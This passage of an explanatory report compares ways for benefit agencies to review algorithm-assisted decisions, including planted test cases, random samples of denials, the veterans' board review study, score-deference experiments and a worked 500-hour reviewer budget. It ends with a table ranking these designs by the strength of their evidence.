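To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, and not just how many they catch, an agency can plant cases with known answers. Experienced staff take closed files, change the identifying details and agree on the right decision for each. They insert a wrong wage in some, a wrongful denial in others, and leave the rest correct. The system mixes these files into the ordinary queue and blocks any resulting payment or letter.

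Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly change 10 of 200 correct decisions. Their detection rate is about 60 percent, give or take 10 points, and their wrongful override rate is about 5 percent. The break-even rule for review requires both figures. The Los Angeles researchers used much the same method, but in a test rather than a live queue.

The planted files should include both overpayments and wrongful denials. A team can have an overall detection rate of 60 percent while catching 45 of 50 overpayments but only 15 of 50 wrongful denials.

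Experienced staff have to take time to write the planted files, and reviewers have to spend time on cases that help no applicant. The results will overstate how well reviewers catch errors if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones, or if staff learn to recognize the files. Planted files also can't test whether a reviewer would phone an applicant and ask the right question.

### Random review of denials and unflagged cases

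Flags and risk scores direct reviewers to cases the software identifies as likely mistakes. To find mistakes the software missed, an agency can draw random samples from all denials and from unflagged approvals. A reviewer reads each file, contacts the household if anything is unclear, and corrects any mistakes. The agency then uses the error rate in each sample to estimate the rate among all such cases.

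Appeals are a poor substitute. Ho and colleagues cite a study of veterans' benefits that found errors were about as common in unappealed cases as in cases overall.

An agency can also draw extra cases from a group it suspects has more errors, if it weights the results by group size. Suppose 1,000 of 6,000 denials are for missed interviews, and the agency reviews 300 of those and 300 of the others. It finds 60 mistakes in the first sample (20 percent) and 15 in the second (5 percent). The estimated error rate for all denials is (1,000 × 20% + 5,000 × 5%) / 6,000, or 7.5 percent. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 12.5 percent, which is too high because missed interviews are half of the cases reviewed but only a sixth of all denials.

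Choosing cases for review by their outcome can push reviewers in one direction. In the early 1980s, Social Security's Bellmon Review initially singled out judges who granted disability benefits unusually often. Lawsuits and political backlash ended the program, and a federal court criticized the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". A review aimed at generous judges can find wrongful approvals, but it also gives judges a reason to deny people who qualify.

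Reviewers of randomly selected cases spend much of their time on correct decisions, so their wrongful overrides can easily outnumber their corrections. The agency could limit wrongful overrides by having a second person confirm any change that would take benefits away.

### Review before payment stops

HMRC stopped child benefit before asking recipients any questions. An agency can instead keep paying while it contacts the person and a reviewer looks at the answer, and stop the benefit only if the evidence supports that.

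If payments continue during a check, some ineligible people receive money in the meantime. At HMRC, at least 72 of every 100 suspensions were wrong. If each check took a month, stopping payments first deprived at least 72 of every 100 suspended families of a month's benefit they were due, whereas continuing to pay would have given at most 28 a month's benefit they weren't due.

Ho and colleagues also think that reviewers' comments are more useful before a decision takes effect, because the official still remembers the case. But early review can fail if reviewers look for too few errors or can't get them corrected, as it did at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals.

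### What the veterans' board measured

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly disability compensation. A veteran who loses can go to a federal court, which may send the case back to the Board (a remand). To reduce remands, the Board had staff attorneys review a random 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions before it issued them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they sent the Board judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft.

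The attorneys reviewed a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The sample was large enough to make these estimates precise.

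Meanwhile, the Board was reporting that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that when reviewers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three quarters of the time.

This does not mean that three quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong. Veterans choose which cases to appeal, and the court often sends a case back because the Board's judge explained the decision badly, not because the veteran should have won. But if reviewers had been finding the faults that mattered to the court, the decisions they passed should have fared better in court than unreviewed ones.

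The Board's accuracy figure was high because it counted very few faults as errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 decisions have faults that would lead a court to return them, but only 60 of those faults are beyond dispute. An agency that counts only the 60 will report 94 percent accuracy, while one that counts all 300 will report 70 percent. Reviewing more cases would make the 94 percent figure more precise, but it would still leave out the kinds of faults found in the other 240 decisions.

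The Board also assessed its own performance, and the results affected its funding. From internal records, Ho and colleagues conclude in their veterans' study that the program was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reporting high accuracy. Earlier, in 2002, Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, found in *Veterans' Benefits* that the Board was understating its accuracy by counting formatting mistakes as errors.

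Many of the problems remained when the same audit agency looked again. Curda (2023) told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that reviewers sampled about 300 drafts a month and looked only for "undebatable" errors. A majority of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could send a judge feedback. The judge could then leave the error in place, and the Board did not monitor whether judges made corrections. Over three fiscal years, the court had sent back about 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

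Restaurant inspections near Seattle show a similar danger. After the county began posting public grades based on inspections, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but Ho and Elias report that independent observers found no appreciable change in risky food handling. The grades seem to have made inspectors more reluctant to record violations.

Ho and colleagues recommend that an agency test its review standard by comparing how often appeals bodies return decisions that passed review with how often they return decisions nobody reviewed. If the rates are the same, the reviewers are probably using the wrong standard. Publishing the sampled decisions without identifying details would let outsiders make the same check.

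### Feeding appeals back into the rules

Correcting one claimant's case does not help the next person if the rule or software that caused the mistake stays the same. An agency can look for such causes by recording the reason for every reversal in a fixed set of categories and checking which reasons recur. It then has to work out whether a recurring error comes from poor training, an unclear rule or faulty code. After fixing the cause, it has to check whether the error becomes less common.

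Social Security learned that reversals alone don't keep errors from recurring. By the early 2000s, the agency knew that appeals were returning cases to judges for much the same reasons as before, and that judges had hardly changed how they decided. It later recorded errors by type and made "heat maps" of the issues and offices with the most errors. Some recurring errors came from unclear policy, which the agency then clarified. Ho and colleagues report that judges could then decide cases more accurately and consistently. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one agency's history and lacks a comparison group.

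Because appeals officers can also be wrong, Social Security lets a judge dispute the reasons for a returned case. If the two sides still disagree, a panel of managers from both levels decides. Handling these disputes takes staff time, on top of the cost of a case system that records the reason for each reversal.

The main weakness of relying on appeals is that errors nobody appeals never enter the data. An agency may also learn to write denials that survive an appeal without making them more accurate. Reviewing a random sample of denials can reveal both problems.

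### Testing whether reviewers use their own judgment

High agreement between officials and software doesn't show whether officials are following the software. Officials may be deferring to the score, or a strong case may both score high and persuade them on its merits. To tell these explanations apart, an agency needs to compare officials' decisions on similar cases shown with different scores.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in admissions at a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that predicted each applicant's chance of admission as a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method but somewhat different historical data, and they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions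 officers would see.

They then looked at the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed. Let *Y*(*H*) be the decision if officers see the higher score and *Y*(*L*) the decision if they see the lower one, with admission counted as 1 and rejection as 0. The effect of the display is the average of

*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)

Each applicant received only one real decision, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of the applicants whose higher score they saw and 4.0 percent of those whose lower score they saw. The difference was 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), so it could easily be due to chance.

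The result rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but when only 4 percent of applicants get in, one point would raise their chances by a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted modest differences. Officers had essays and recommendation letters to consider, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, not as a recommendation.

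A benefit agency could run the same test with two fraud models of similar accuracy. Suppose officials stop payments in 25 percent of disputed cases when the screen shows "high risk" and in 10 percent when it shows "low risk". The display would account for the 15-point difference. But a difference of zero would not prove that officials had good judgment, because an official who tossed a coin would also ignore the score. The agency would also need cases with known answers to learn whether independence from the score leads to better decisions.

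### Why the effects may change with time

A reviewer who checks a new tool carefully at first may trust it too much after months of correct outputs. She may also start to ignore its flags if many are false, or gradually learn when it is reliable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

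They propose comparing decisions made at the same time by people with different histories of using a tool. For example, an agency might measure these detection rates after six months:

| Reviewers | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| **Have never had the tool** | 60% |
| **Are using it for the first time** | 70% |
| **Have used it for six months** | 55% |
| **Used it until today and now work without it** | 50% |

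The tool immediately improves reviewers' performance by 10 points, but habit then lowers it by 15, so in the long run they do 5 points worse than without it. Reviewers who lose the tool also do 10 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that some of their skill has faded. A one-day trial would have shown only the 10-point gain.

To measure all of these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some reviewers to have the tool throughout and others never to have it. The rest would gain or lose it on different dates. They support the design with mathematics and simulations, not a field trial. Splitting reviewers among so many groups makes the estimates less precise, so a small office may have too few staff to use it.

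### Oversight beyond the individual reviewer

All of these designs assume that the agency has already chosen its software. In their 2025 guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that oversight should begin earlier. They think the most effective way to limit harm is to ask whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use it if it doesn't.

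Where an algorithm is appropriate, they want people to oversee it from planning and purchase through daily use to retirement. The overseers would need the power to change, suspend or end its use. Current benefit recipients would also have a say in these decisions because they are among the people the system can harm.

The best argument for this approach is that reviewers usually come too late to fix a fault that affects many cases. Suppose a bad income rule causes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions. If reviewers check a random tenth of the cases and correct half of the errors in them, they will fix about 50. Someone who can stop the rule before launch prevents all 1,000. A recipient with irregular wages may recognize the problem from a description of the rule, as many people in Michigan might have done if they had been told that earnings would be averaged.

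But recipients and advocates can't foresee every fault, and an agency can consult them without changing anything. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban base their proposal on policy expertise, existing research and experience of challenging harmful systems, and they acknowledge that research does not yet show which oversight methods work best in benefit programs. Their proposal could prevent some errors, but the agency would still need reviewers to look for the rest.

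Walter suggests a test that could connect the two levels of oversight. Before an agency relies on reviewers, it should compare the results of decisions with and without their intervention. He thinks the agency should not count on them as a safeguard if they don't prevent harm.

### A month with 500 reviewer hours

Suppose an agency has 500 hours of reviewer time a month and software that flags specific problems in approvals before payment. It could divide the time like this:

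| Work | Cases | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking specific flags** | 2,400 | 5 | 200 |
| **Reviewing random denials** | 600 | 20 | 200 |
| **Blind second readings** | 300 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | | | 500 |

If half of the flags are real and reviewers correct 80 percent of those, the flag checks will fix 960 errors, at 12.5 minutes of review per error. If reviewers also find that 60 of the 600 denials are wrong, the denial reviews take 200 minutes per error. A manager who looked only at corrections per hour would therefore stop reviewing denials.

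But the flag checks can't find a wrongful denial, and the random sample also provides information about the denials nobody reviewed. Sixty errors in 600 cases is 10 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 600) = 0.024

or about 2.4 percentage points. If the agency issues 6,000 denials a month, roughly 460 to 740 of them are probably wrong. Halving the margin would require four times as many reviews, or 800 hours. The sample is also too small to compare ten local offices each month. With 60 denials from each, an office at 10 percent would have a margin of more than 7 points.

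The margin covers only the luck of the draw, not the errors that reviewers miss. The agency can estimate those by taking the 300 blind second readings from the 600 denials. Suppose the first readers found 30 wrongful denials among these 300, the second readers also found 30, and 24 were the same. Each group caught 24 of the 30 that the other found, which suggests a detection rate of 80 percent. The estimated number of wrongful denials among the 300 is then

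30 × 30 / 24 = 37.5

This raises the estimated error rate from 10 to 12.5 percent. The true rate could be higher if both readers missed the same difficult cases, or lower if they called some correct denials wrong. A third person should settle the 12 cases that only one reader thought were wrong, which would take about four more hours.

Under the plan, unflagged approvals get no random review, so the agency might sample them instead of denials every fourth month. It could also replace 60 of the flag checks with planted cases, which would take five hours. If each denial takes 30 minutes to review instead of 20, the 600 denial reviews will take 300 hours, and the agency will have to cut something else.

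### Ranking the designs by evidence

This ranking is based on the strength of the evidence above about what each design does, not how well it works. A design that failed a good test can therefore rank above a promising one with weaker evidence.

| Design | Main evidence | Result | Main limit for benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second reader** | Randomized trial with food inspectors | 17–19% more violations detected, and more consistency | Inspectors also discussed their scores |
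| **Review before a decision takes effect** | Random selection among nearly 600,000 veterans' cases | No appreciable effect on appeals or remands | Tested one program with a lenient standard |
| **Random review of denials and unflagged cases** | Sampling theory and long use by agencies | Error rate with a known margin | Corrects only the sampled cases |
| **Explanations** | Online experiment that Walter summarizes | Better at spotting bias, but no better at deciding | Participants were not benefit reviewers |
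| **Planted cases** | Los Angeles experiment with known wrong answers | Measured how often caseworkers resisted wrong advice | A test, not a live queue |
| **Specific flags** | SNAP simulation and Social Security's experience | Less staff time in the simulation; fewer errors at the agency | Depends on assumptions and uncontrolled comparisons |
| **Feedback from appeals into the rules** | History of Social Security's program | Clearer policy and reports of more consistent decisions | No comparison group |
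| **Provisional judgment first** | Simulation with language models | 16.7–43.1 points less error correction when advice came first | No human reviewers |
| **Confidence scores** | Yorke's comparison of eight setups | Scores varied widely while accuracy barely changed | Tested the scores, not how reviewers use them |
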